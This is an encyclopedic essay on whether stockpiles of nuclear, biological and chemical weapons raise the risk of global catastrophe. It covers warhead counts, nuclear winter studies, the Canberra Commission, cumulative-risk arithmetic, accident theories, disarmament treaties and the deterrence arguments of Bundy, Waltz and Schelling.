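# Does the mere existence of weapons of mass destruction raise catastrophic risk?

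## What it means for a weapon to be dangerous without intent

Some writers on security and ethics hold that stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, make a global catastrophe more likely even if no owner intends to use them. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does lasting damage to civilisation. Some opponents answer that the stockpiles prevent major wars. Others agree that there is a danger but attribute it to how states deploy, guard and command the weapons, and think careful owners could make it very small.

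Weapons have killed people whom nobody meant to kill. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over the southern part of the city, killing more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's role only in 1992. Nobody had ordered an attack; the deaths resulted from a stock of spores, a fault in a building and the direction of the wind. The accident fell far short of a global catastrophe because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. Whether a weapon that nobody intends to use could cause harm on a global scale depends a good deal on the type of weapon.

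### The weapons that exist

Chemical weapons poison people who breathe in or touch an agent such as sarin or mustard gas. The agent thins out and breaks down, so the number of casualties depends on how much escapes and how many people are nearby. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their stocks. The United States finished destroying its own in July 2023, the last of more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. That total excludes undeclared stocks. North Korea never joined the convention, and international investigators concluded that Syria, which did join, used sarin in 2017, after giving up its declared stock.

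Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to cause disease. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was already a member when anthrax spores escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Nobody can therefore give a trustworthy count of the weapons that exist. A contagious agent multiplies after it escapes, so one release could in principle start a pandemic.

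Nuclear weapons are the only weapons of mass destruction that states still hold openly and in large numbers. Nine states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the table below, deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, stored warheads would need some preparation before use, and retired warheads await dismantlement.

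| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

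Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen by more than four fifths since its peak of about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, though part of that increase reflects a reassessment of Russian forces rather than new weapons.

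These figures are approximate because most of the nine governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Kristensen and Korda base their figure for North Korea on the nuclear material it could have produced. They estimate that this would be enough for at least 90 warheads, and that North Korea has assembled perhaps 60.

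### Four routes to harm

A stockpile can lead to mass death in four ways. In deliberate use, a leader orders an attack as an act of policy. In unauthorised use, someone with access uses a weapon without a lawful order. In an accidental detonation or release, a weapon goes off or an agent escapes without anyone intending it. In an inadvertent war, leaders order an attack because they wrongly believe they are under attack, or they escalate a crisis into a war that neither side wanted.

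Deliberate use requires the owner's intent. Unauthorised use also requires someone's intent, but that person may be a rogue officer or a thief, and the owner may oppose the use. An accident can happen without anyone intending to use the weapon, through a fire, a dropped bomb or a missing air filter. Inadvertent war is harder to classify, because a leader who launches in the false belief that missiles are incoming intends to fire but does not want the war she is starting.

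The phrase "no owner means to use them" therefore excludes less than it seems to. Most nuclear-armed governments say they hope never to fight a nuclear war, but they intend to retaliate if attacked, and a false alarm can look like an attack. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Department of Defense believes China is now moving towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The department says Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This is a rival's assessment, and the system also appears to require confirmation by ground radar. If the assessment is right, though, a state can sincerely keep its promise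 of no first use and still acquire the ability to start a nuclear war by mistake.

A leader's own staff can also give her bad information. In SIPRI's yearbook summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warned that leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis. The same summary describes the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. A commander at such a base could easily have mistaken a conventional raid for the start of something worse. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, so the episode is evidence of the hazard and of the caution that nuclear weapons can induce.

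These routes to catastrophe can combine. An accidental explosion might remain a local disaster in peacetime, but during a crisis it might persuade a government that the enemy had struck. Each new state that acquires the weapons adds another set of guards, sensors and leaders that could fail.

### The world without the weapons

Saying that the weapons raise the risk means comparing the present world with one without them, and people who disagree often have different alternatives in mind. One alternative is a world in which nobody ever learned to split the atom, but no policy can bring that about. A more relevant alternative is a world in which states have dismantled their arsenals but still know how to rebuild them.

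A disarmed world could still be close to rearmament, because dismantling a warhead does not destroy its core. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, at a plant in Texas, and perhaps 4,000 of the uranium components that make up a warhead's second stage at another in Tennessee. A disarmed country that kept such a store could rebuild much faster than one that had to begin with uranium ore. Its rivals would know this, and in a serious crisis they might race to rebuild first. A treaty that also destroyed the pits would make rebuilding take longer, but engineers would still know how to build warheads.

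The comparison becomes clearer with a little notation. Over some period, say a century, let N₁ be the chance of a nuclear catastrophe in the world with arsenals, and N₀ the chance in the disarmed world, where it could happen only after someone rearmed or cheated. Let C₁ and C₀ be the chances of a catastrophe from war by other means in the same two worlds. As long as all four are small, adding them gives a fair approximation of the total, and the arsenals raise the total risk if

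N₁ − N₀ > C₀ − C₁.

The left side is the extra nuclear danger from keeping the weapons, and the right side is the reduction, if any, in the danger of other great wars. Past accidents and false alarms are evidence about N₁ but don't settle the other three terms. Peace between nuclear-armed rivals is evidence mainly about C₁, and we can't infer anything about the difference from it without estimating what would have happened without the weapons.

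The answer also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then alive. If a repetition of it would not count as a global catastrophe, the catastrophic risk that the weapons avert shrinks towards zero, and the arsenals look bad almost by definition. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, the weapons might avert a great deal of catastrophic risk.

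### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "the mere existence of these weapons is dangerous" can mean at least three things, and people often use arguments for one to support another.

Calling a weapon dangerous without intent may mean only that the risk is greater than zero. Hardly anyone disputes this for nuclear weapons, since any existing warhead can explode. But the nuclear risk is also greater than zero in a disarmed world where people still know how to build warheads, so this observation alone gives no reason to prefer either an armed or a disarmed world.

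It may mean that the weapons' existence raises total catastrophic risk, which is the inequality above. This is the sense that defenders and critics of deterrence disagree about. A person can accept that every warhead carries some chance of accident and still deny that the total risk is higher, just as a doctor can accept that a vaccine has side effects and still recommend it.

Or it may mean that the weapon's existence makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the annual probability of catastrophe is p, and it stays the same every year regardless of what happened in earlier years, the cumulative probability over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an illustrative 1 per cent a year, this is 63 per cent after one century and above 99 per cent after five, and it approaches certainty as the number of years grows.

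The weak point is the assumption that p, the yearly probability of catastrophe, never falls. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and that better safeguards, or better relations between states, halve it every ten years. The cumulative probability then levels off at about 18 per cent, however long the weapons last. A small but permanent risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly chances add up without limit, but a risk that shrinks fast enough does not. States might also give up the weapons before a catastrophe happens.

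If the disarmed world also has a constant risk of catastrophe, from rearmament or from other wars, catastrophe is certain there too, given enough time. The two worlds then differ in how long the wait is likely to be. The average wait is a hundred years at a risk of 1 per cent a year, and a thousand years at 0.1 per cent. That difference could matter enormously, but it is a difference in the size of the risk, so we still have to compare the total risk in each world.

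### What would make a nuclear war global

Blast, heat and radiation do most of their damage in and around the places where bombs fall. Smoke is the main way a nuclear war could kill people on every continent. If soot from burning cities rose above the weather, rain could not wash it out, and sunlight would warm it and lift it higher, where it could remain for years. Less light would reach the ground, so the land would cool and harvests would fail. Scientists named this nuclear winter in the 1980s.

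More recent simulations, which feed a climate model's output into crop and fishery models, estimate how many people could go without food. In the mildest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. The attacks kill 27 million people and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. World calorie production from the main crops falls by 7 per cent, and by the end of the second year 255 million people have no food. In the most severe case, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each strike the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. They kill 360 million people directly and send up 150 million tonnes of soot. Croplands cool by almost 15 °C, crop calories fall by about 90 per cent, and more than 5 billion people go without food, out of a simulated world population of 6.7 billion. The number of people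 without food is roughly nine times the number killed by the bombs in the smaller war and fifteen times in the larger one, and most of the hungry live in countries that were not attacked.

These totals depend on what people do, and much of the toll comes from politics rather than the climate. The simulations assume that international trade in food stops, that stored food is gone after a year, that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Under the most generous assumptions, in which every country shares equally, households waste nothing and people get all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the second most severe case. But hundreds of millions of people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew more than enough food, so equal sharing after a nuclear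 war seems unlikely.

The largest simulated war uses more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states now have deployed. In the simulation that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, India and Pakistan fire 500 weapons, but by SIPRI's count they have 360 between them. They have enough warheads for a war with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, though those warheads may not be that powerful. In the simulations, that war produces 37 million tonnes of soot and leaves about 2 billion people without food.

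The simulations begin with the soot already in the stratosphere, so they cannot show that burning cities would put it there. That earlier step is the greatest physical uncertainty. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, places the largest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in human behaviour at the end of the causal chain. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s. Blast can put out flames or leave smouldering rubble, and nobody knows how much of the soot would be washed out by rain as it rose. The committee proposed four wars for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and judged that a state would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. It ran no models of its own and gave no death tolls for the four wars, and its terms of reference excluded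 radioactive fallout.

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether soot from a nuclear war would get there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that their views largely follow who employs them. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it. Ross sides with the universities and points to the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal. That interest is a reason to read the laboratories' work with care, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. Wildfires provide some direct evidence. Smoke from the fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. However, those fires carried at most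 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the mildest war in the simulations, and they burned forest rather than cities. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

Even the mildest of these famines would require a hundred detonations. A single accidental detonation could destroy a city, but it would not darken the sky over other continents. It would become a global danger mainly if a government mistook it for an attack and retaliated. A contagious agent that escaped from a biological weapons laboratory could spread across the world without a second mistake like that.

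## The view that possession is itself the danger

The report of the Canberra Commission (1996) is still a standard reference for people who believe that nuclear weapons endanger everyone, whoever holds them and for whatever purpose. The Australian government appointed the commission's 17 members in November 1995 to propose practical steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. Some, such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had campaigned for that goal for decades. Others came from the nuclear establishment, such as General Lee Butler, who had commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994.

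The usual summary of the Canberra Commission's argument comes from Evans (2000), who was Australia's foreign minister when the government appointed the commission. In *The Canberra Commission On The Elimination Of Nuclear Weapons*, he reduced the case to three propositions: as long as any state has nuclear weapons, others will want them; the idea that a state can keep them forever and never use them, by accident or by decision, "defies credibility"; and any use would be catastrophic.

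The commission itself was sometimes more guarded. In the body of its report, it applied the phrase "defies credibility" only to "large numbers" of weapons, and elsewhere it described a "high risk" of use through accident or inadvertence rather than a certainty.

Later commissions repeated the argument, and one chaired by the former Swedish diplomat Hans Blix extended it to biological and chemical weapons. Its members saw "a high risk" that someone would one day use any such weapons left in any arsenal, according to UN News' *Annan welcomes report urging broad steps to prevent terrorists from getting WMDs* (2006). In Arms Control Today's *Interview With Dr. Hans Blix*, Blix said that no nuclear weapons are in secure hands, because forces stand on alert, governments misunderstand each other and regimes change. Because regimes change, trusting the present government with a stockpile also requires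 trusting its successors.

Evans returned to the propositions in *Eliminating Nuclear Threats* (2009), the report of the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which he co-chaired with the former Japanese foreign minister Yoriko Kawaguchi. They added that the world had escaped catastrophe by "sheer luck" and proposed a halfway point of no more than 2,000 warheads worldwide by 2025. In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had about six times that number.

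Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any use of a nuclear weapon would be catastrophic.
2. If states keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, someone will eventually use one, by accident or by decision.
3. As long as any state has the weapons, others will want them, so a few careful owners cannot keep them to themselves.
4. A world that had eliminated the weapons would not face a danger as great as the one it had removed.
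5. Therefore states should eliminate the weapons, and no lesser measure gives complete protection.

The conclusion depends on the premise about the disarmed world, which the three propositions leave out. The Canberra Commission did argue for that premise, writing that the only military use left for nuclear weapons is to deter other people's nuclear weapons, and that this need would vanish along with the weapons. This is a good reply to a government that keeps a bomb only because its rival has one, but it does not answer someone who thinks the bomb also deters conventional wars. The commissioners granted that deterrence may have made the superpowers more cautious during the Cold War. They judged that the risks of keeping arsenals forever "far outweigh" any such benefit, but did not estimate either.

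Any use of a nuclear weapon would be catastrophic for the city it hit, but a global catastrophe would require many detonations. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022) extends the commission's reasoning to large nuclear wars. He accepts that the next nuclear strike may be small and aimed at soldiers, but finds it no more plausible that states will keep every nuclear conflict small for the rest of history than that they will avoid such conflicts altogether. The case for a global danger therefore depends on the same claim as the case for eventual use, that a small risk, repeated for long enough, becomes a certainty.

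### When a small yearly risk becomes a certainty

The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow made this claim to an audience of scientists around 1960, before the Canberra Commission. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he called it a statistical truth that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and he thought the motives did not matter.

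Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe this year, p₂ the probability next year if this year passes safely, and so on. The chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the cumulative probability of catastrophe is one minus that product. If every year carries the same risk p, this is the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives a cumulative risk of about 10 per cent over a century.

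When the yearly risks are small, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is close to 1 − e⁻ˢ, where S is the sum of all the yearly risks and e is about 2.718. Catastrophe is certain in the long run if and only if S grows without limit. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the first ten years add 0.1 to S, the next ten add 0.05, and the ten after that add 0.025. S never passes 0.2, so the cumulative probability levels off at about 18 per cent.

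Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, proved that if the risk of war falls by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. They also proved that this probability is 1 if the risk does not fall, or if the yearly reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. In the second case, the risk levels off above zero. The table gives an example of this, in which the first year's cut is a fifth and each later cut is half the size of the one before. The starting risks are illustrative and not based on evidence about nuclear weapons.

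| Annual probability of catastrophe | Over 100 years | Over 500 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99% | certain |
| 0.1% every year | 10% | 39% | certain |
| 1%, halved every ten years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, cut by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1%, cut by a fifth, then a tenth, then a twentieth and so on | 48% | 96% | certain |

The Canberra argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that the risk will not fall fast enough for long enough. Nobody can establish that mathematically, because it is a forecast about how governments and armed forces will behave over centuries.

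The American political scientist Joseph Nye thinks the forecast is too gloomy. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), he objects that the usual comparison with tossing a coin is misleading, because one toss does not affect the next, whereas a crisis changes the people who live through it. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. He also notes that in 1960 Snow called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". The failure of Snow's forecast is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it is consistent with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which would leave about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war in any given decade.

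Nye's point about crises does not refute the formula, because each yearly risk in the product can already reflect what happened before. He needs a reason to think that the risks keep falling. He borrows an example from the physicist Richard Garwin, in which the risk is cut by a fifth every year, and concludes that people can live moral lives with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war for all time. But at that rate, the risk would have to fall by a factor of more than nine every decade, and after thirty years it would have to be below one in 80,000 a year. Neither man shows that any government has managed this.

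Rendall answers the argument from human choice by pointing out that murder is also a human act and partly under our control, yet if a city has ten murders a year, we can be confident that someone will be murdered there in the next decade. He makes an exception for drastic change, but gives a reason why it may not come. People alive today get the benefits of deterrence, such as status and perhaps fewer conventional wars, while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Each generation can reasonably hope that the war will come after its own time, so it leaves the problem to the next.

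The record since the Cold War fits neither forecast well. Rendall's reasoning would not lead us to expect the deep cuts in warheads since 1986. But New START has lapsed, and the number of usable warheads is rising again. The number of warheads is also a poor measure of yearly risk, since a few badly guarded weapons could be more dangerous than many well-guarded ones. Still, the record suggests that progress can stop or go backwards, and a risk that falls for thirty years and then rises does not follow the favourable rows of the table.

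The same mathematics also counts against the commission's remedy. Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, compared deterrence in his 1980s essay *Nuclear War* to Russian roulette played every day with a many-chambered gun. He concluded that the many small daily chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. He added that neither halving the arsenals nor abolishing them would change this, because people would still know how to build the weapons and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. He blamed the readiness to go to war at all. He has since become more careful about the long run. In a 2021 exchange in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he estimated the risk for the coming year only, reasoning that major events would change it later.

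### Why safeguards might never remove the risk

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to doubt that engineers and officers can bring the risk of an accident close to zero by finding and fixing each fault. He studied accidents in nuclear power plants and other hazardous industries, and concluded that some systems produce accidents because of the way their parts fit together, however good their staff. He called these "normal accidents" because they belong to the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

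In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Borrie applies the theory to nuclear weapons. The theory starts from the fact that parts fail in every system. A single failure usually does little harm if the operators can see and understand it. Perrow was concerned with systems that have interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers never planned. For instance, one component may serve several functions, so its failure causes several faults at once in places that seem unconnected. The operators then cannot tell what is going on, and they may apply the remedy for a different fault.

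Operators would probably work out what had gone wrong if they had time, but in a tightly coupled system they don't, because whatever happens to one part immediately affects the next. Perrow expected that in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small failures would eventually run out of control before anyone understood it.

Nuclear forces on alert look like such a system. Satellites, radars, computers, communication links, crews and missiles depend on each other, and a leader may have only minutes to decide. Borrie argues that deterrence requires forces like this. He cites the American analyst Bruce Blair, who found that measures that make the weapons quick to fire on a proper order compete with measures that prevent firing without one, especially in a crisis.

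An engineer would naturally add another safeguard. If each of two safety devices fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if a fire disables both once in every 10,000 times, the pair fails about once in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent, though still only a tenth as often as a single device.

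Perrow went further and thought an added safeguard could make matters worse. It creates new connections through which a fault can spread, makes the system harder to understand, and may encourage people to take risks because they feel protected. The US Air Force, for example, kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 a bomber on that duty crashed close to the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, the radar and the aircraft would have gone silent together, as they would in an attack.

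Other scholars had reached a more hopeful view of dangerous technology. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run hazardous operations every day with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Their account became known as high reliability theory. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, pay for back-up equipment and people, train constantly and learn from small errors. They also let the person on the spot decide. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop an aircraft from landing if he or she sees a hazard.

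The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents in American nuclear forces. The American case was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had kept thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan still concluded that the organisation controlling them had the features the theory associates with accidents. He also found indiscipline, heavy drinking, drug use and mental illness among people who worked with the weapons, despite screening.

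La Porte objected that Sagan had made a straw man of the Berkeley research. He and his colleagues had studied how certain organisations did so well, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. The correction is fair, but it also means that high reliability theory offers no assurance that the yearly risk will ever reach zero.

Sagan's case against the hopeful view is that nuclear forces lack the conditions that make an aircraft carrier safe. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day and sees its mistakes at once, but nobody can practise a nuclear war. Complex systems need people on the spot to make decisions, as they do on a carrier's deck, but governments want only top leaders to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. Secrecy and fear of blame lead people to misreport errors, so others cannot learn from them. Commanders also have goals other than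 safety. Borrie reports that in the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices that scientists had proposed for its warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Sagan concluded that those who claim states can manage the weapons safely for ever bear the burden of proof.

That last step can be questioned. Defenders of the arsenals can reply that those who want to abolish them have an equal burden to show that a disarmed world would be safe. The theory is also hard to test, because Perrow gave no rate at which normal accidents occur, so a long period without one never counts against him. Near-accidents are hard to interpret too, because in each of them some safeguards failed and at least one held. The theory gives good grounds for thinking that the risk has a minimum above zero, but almost none for saying what that minimum is. If it were one in a million a year,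 "certain in the end" would mean an average wait of about a million years.

Tight coupling is also partly a matter of choice. A state that stores its warheads away from its missiles needs hours or days to fire them, which gives its officers more time to discover a mistake. The immediate steps that the Canberra commissioners asked governments to take included taking nuclear forces off alert and removing the warheads from the missiles. They expected the first to "reduce dramatically" the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. So by their own account, much of the danger comes from posture, meaning how the weapons are deployed, alerted, guarded and commanded.

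They answered that such restraint would not last. They did not believe that a world of small, quiet arsenals would be stable, because "nuclear forces by their mere existence will have high salience", meaning that governments would go on treating the weapons as important. This is the purest form of the view that possession is the danger, and it is a claim about politics rather than engineering. China's long practice of keeping warheads and missiles apart is evidence against it, though China's reported move towards launch on warning supports it.

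### From banning use to banning possession

Governments have already accepted part of this view in law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use poison gas or bacteria in war, but it does not stop them from making or storing either. Many governments joined on the condition that they could still retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol amounted to a promise not to use such weapons first, and the great powers kept large stocks.

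In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered the destruction of its stocks. He cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the chance of a global epidemic. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its first article bans possession and does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans both possession and use and has inspectors to check that members comply.

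These treaties show that states can agree to treat possession of a whole class of weapons as unacceptable, but they are weaker evidence that states will do the same with nuclear weapons. Evans observes that the argument "we need them because others have them" has no appeal for chemical and biological weapons but has been extremely persistent for nuclear ones. One likely reason is that the strongest powers had other ways to deter an attack. Nixon gave up biological weapons while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads, and his advisers doubted that germs had much military value. States can also break a ban on possession in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

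The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons extends the ban on possession to the remaining class of weapons of mass destruction. UN General Assembly members adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. It forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

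The parties have since attacked deterrence itself. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi e mette in discussione la* (2025) reports their 2025 declaration that deterrence rests on the existence of nuclear risk, which threatens everyone's survival. A defender of deterrence could agree that it depends on risk. The weapons make an enemy cautious because war between nuclear-armed states might get out of hand. The two sides disagree about whether the caution is worth the risk.

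The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference met at the UN in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 parties and another 26 states that had signed but not ratified it. Including 46 observers, almost 150 of the UN's 193 members took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*. In their declaration, the parties called nuclear weapons an acute threat to every state's security and condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and warning systems. They also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments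 and others willing to help, but put off creating a trust fund for those communities.

Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference that nobody can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and Japan and the members of NATO did not attend even as observers, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Parke argued that the treaty still influences the nuclear powers, and pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. Both concern the damage from past explosions. No state had its own nuclear weapons when it joined the treaty, so nobody has yet dismantled a warhead because of it.

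## The view that the weapons prevent war by existing

The existence of nuclear weapons can help prevent war, whatever anyone intends. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made this case in The New York Review of Books in June 1983, in an essay on the US Catholic bishops' letter about war and peace. He argued that as long as each side would still have many thermonuclear weapons after the worst surprise attack, nobody could know what would happen in a war between them, and this uncertainty would make both sides careful. He called the effect existential deterrence because it comes from the weapons' existence and depends little on strategic theories, declared policies or promises to allies.

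If Bundy was right, a government gains very little from a larger arsenal or a more aggressive doctrine once some of its weapons can survive an attack. He favored neither, and a year earlier he had joined three other former officials in urging NATO to consider a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) applied similar reasoning to states that did not yet have the bomb. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide for its own security. Governments go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, and they often misjudge. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although they believed their forces were evenly matched. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make such mistakes less likely, because a leader doesn't need a close estimate of the enemy's strength to see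 that she could lose several cities.

Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to remove an old motive for war, because a state that can punish an invader does not need to conquer land as a buffer. A state defending its own territory usually cares more about the outcome than the state trying to take it, so its threat to retaliate is more believable. He thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack, since even a poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and no general could promise to destroy all the real ones in a first strike. Waltz foresaw a world of "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states. He thought that if the weapons spread slowly enough for governments to get used to them, this world would be safer than most people feared.

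In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book that shares its title with the 1981 paper, Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed mainly about organisations. Each state in Waltz's theory behaves like a single careful person. Sagan, a historian of American nuclear accidents, replied that armed forces have their own habits and interests, which may lead them to favour a preventive attack or leave weapons exposed. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if the question is whether anyone will ever use a nuclear weapon again, but if Waltz were wrong about one small nuclear war, he could still be right that the weapons had prevented something worse.

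Bundy and Waltz therefore agree with the Canberra commissioners that the weapons affect events merely by existing, but disagree about whether this raises or lowers the overall danger. In terms of the earlier inequality, defenders of the arsenals claim that the reduction in the danger of other great wars, C₀ − C₁, is larger than the added nuclear danger, N₁ − N₀.

Waltz did not quite claim this for the largest wars. He thought a failure of deterrence would probably stay small, because "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would sober everyone. A critical review, The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, described this as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets". But Waltz conceded that an uncontrolled war between the superpowers would be catastrophic, and that someone who feared the world's destruction might prefer conventionally armed great powers, which would fight more often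 but do less damage. He set that preference aside because the choice had "effectively disappeared" once the United States built the bomb. His argument is about how to live with the weapons, and a reader could accept nearly all of it and still believe that they raise the risk of a global catastrophe.

### How a threat can work if nobody would choose to carry it out

An old problem with deterrence is that once a country's cities have been destroyed, retaliation will not bring them back and may provoke further strikes. A calm leader might therefore decide not to retaliate, and an enemy who expects this has no reason to fear her threat.

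The American economist Thomas Schelling accepted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that nobody will believe a threat to choose a suicidal war. He argued that a government can still make a believable threat by creating a situation in which war might happen without anyone choosing it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

Suppose one superpower moves against an ally of the other. Both put their forces on alert, officers begin to expect an attack, and everyone has more reason to act quickly. A false alarm, a mechanical fault or a panicking commander is now more likely to start a war. The aggressor can see that his move has raised this risk and that withdrawing would lower it. He may withdraw even if he is sure his opponent does not want to fight.

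Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, she will not believe him. If he starts to rock the boat so that it might tip over, she has a reason to row. Schelling also described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody knows exactly where they will start to slip. He rejected the usual picture of the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

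Even a quite small risk of all-out war can deter. An aggressor does better to hold back when the chance that his move starts such a war, multiplied by what he would lose in it, is greater than what he would gain from the move. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, any chance above one in a thousand should be enough. A sane government might also be willing to create a small risk. In Schelling's example, a government makes a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the threat fails, the government still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping that war.

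Forcing an enemy to undo something he has already done is more dangerous than deterring him from doing it, because the risk has to continue until he complies. Schelling considered a 1 per cent risk of war for each week of delay. The probability of war would be almost 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. Such a threat makes sense only if the enemy can comply quickly.

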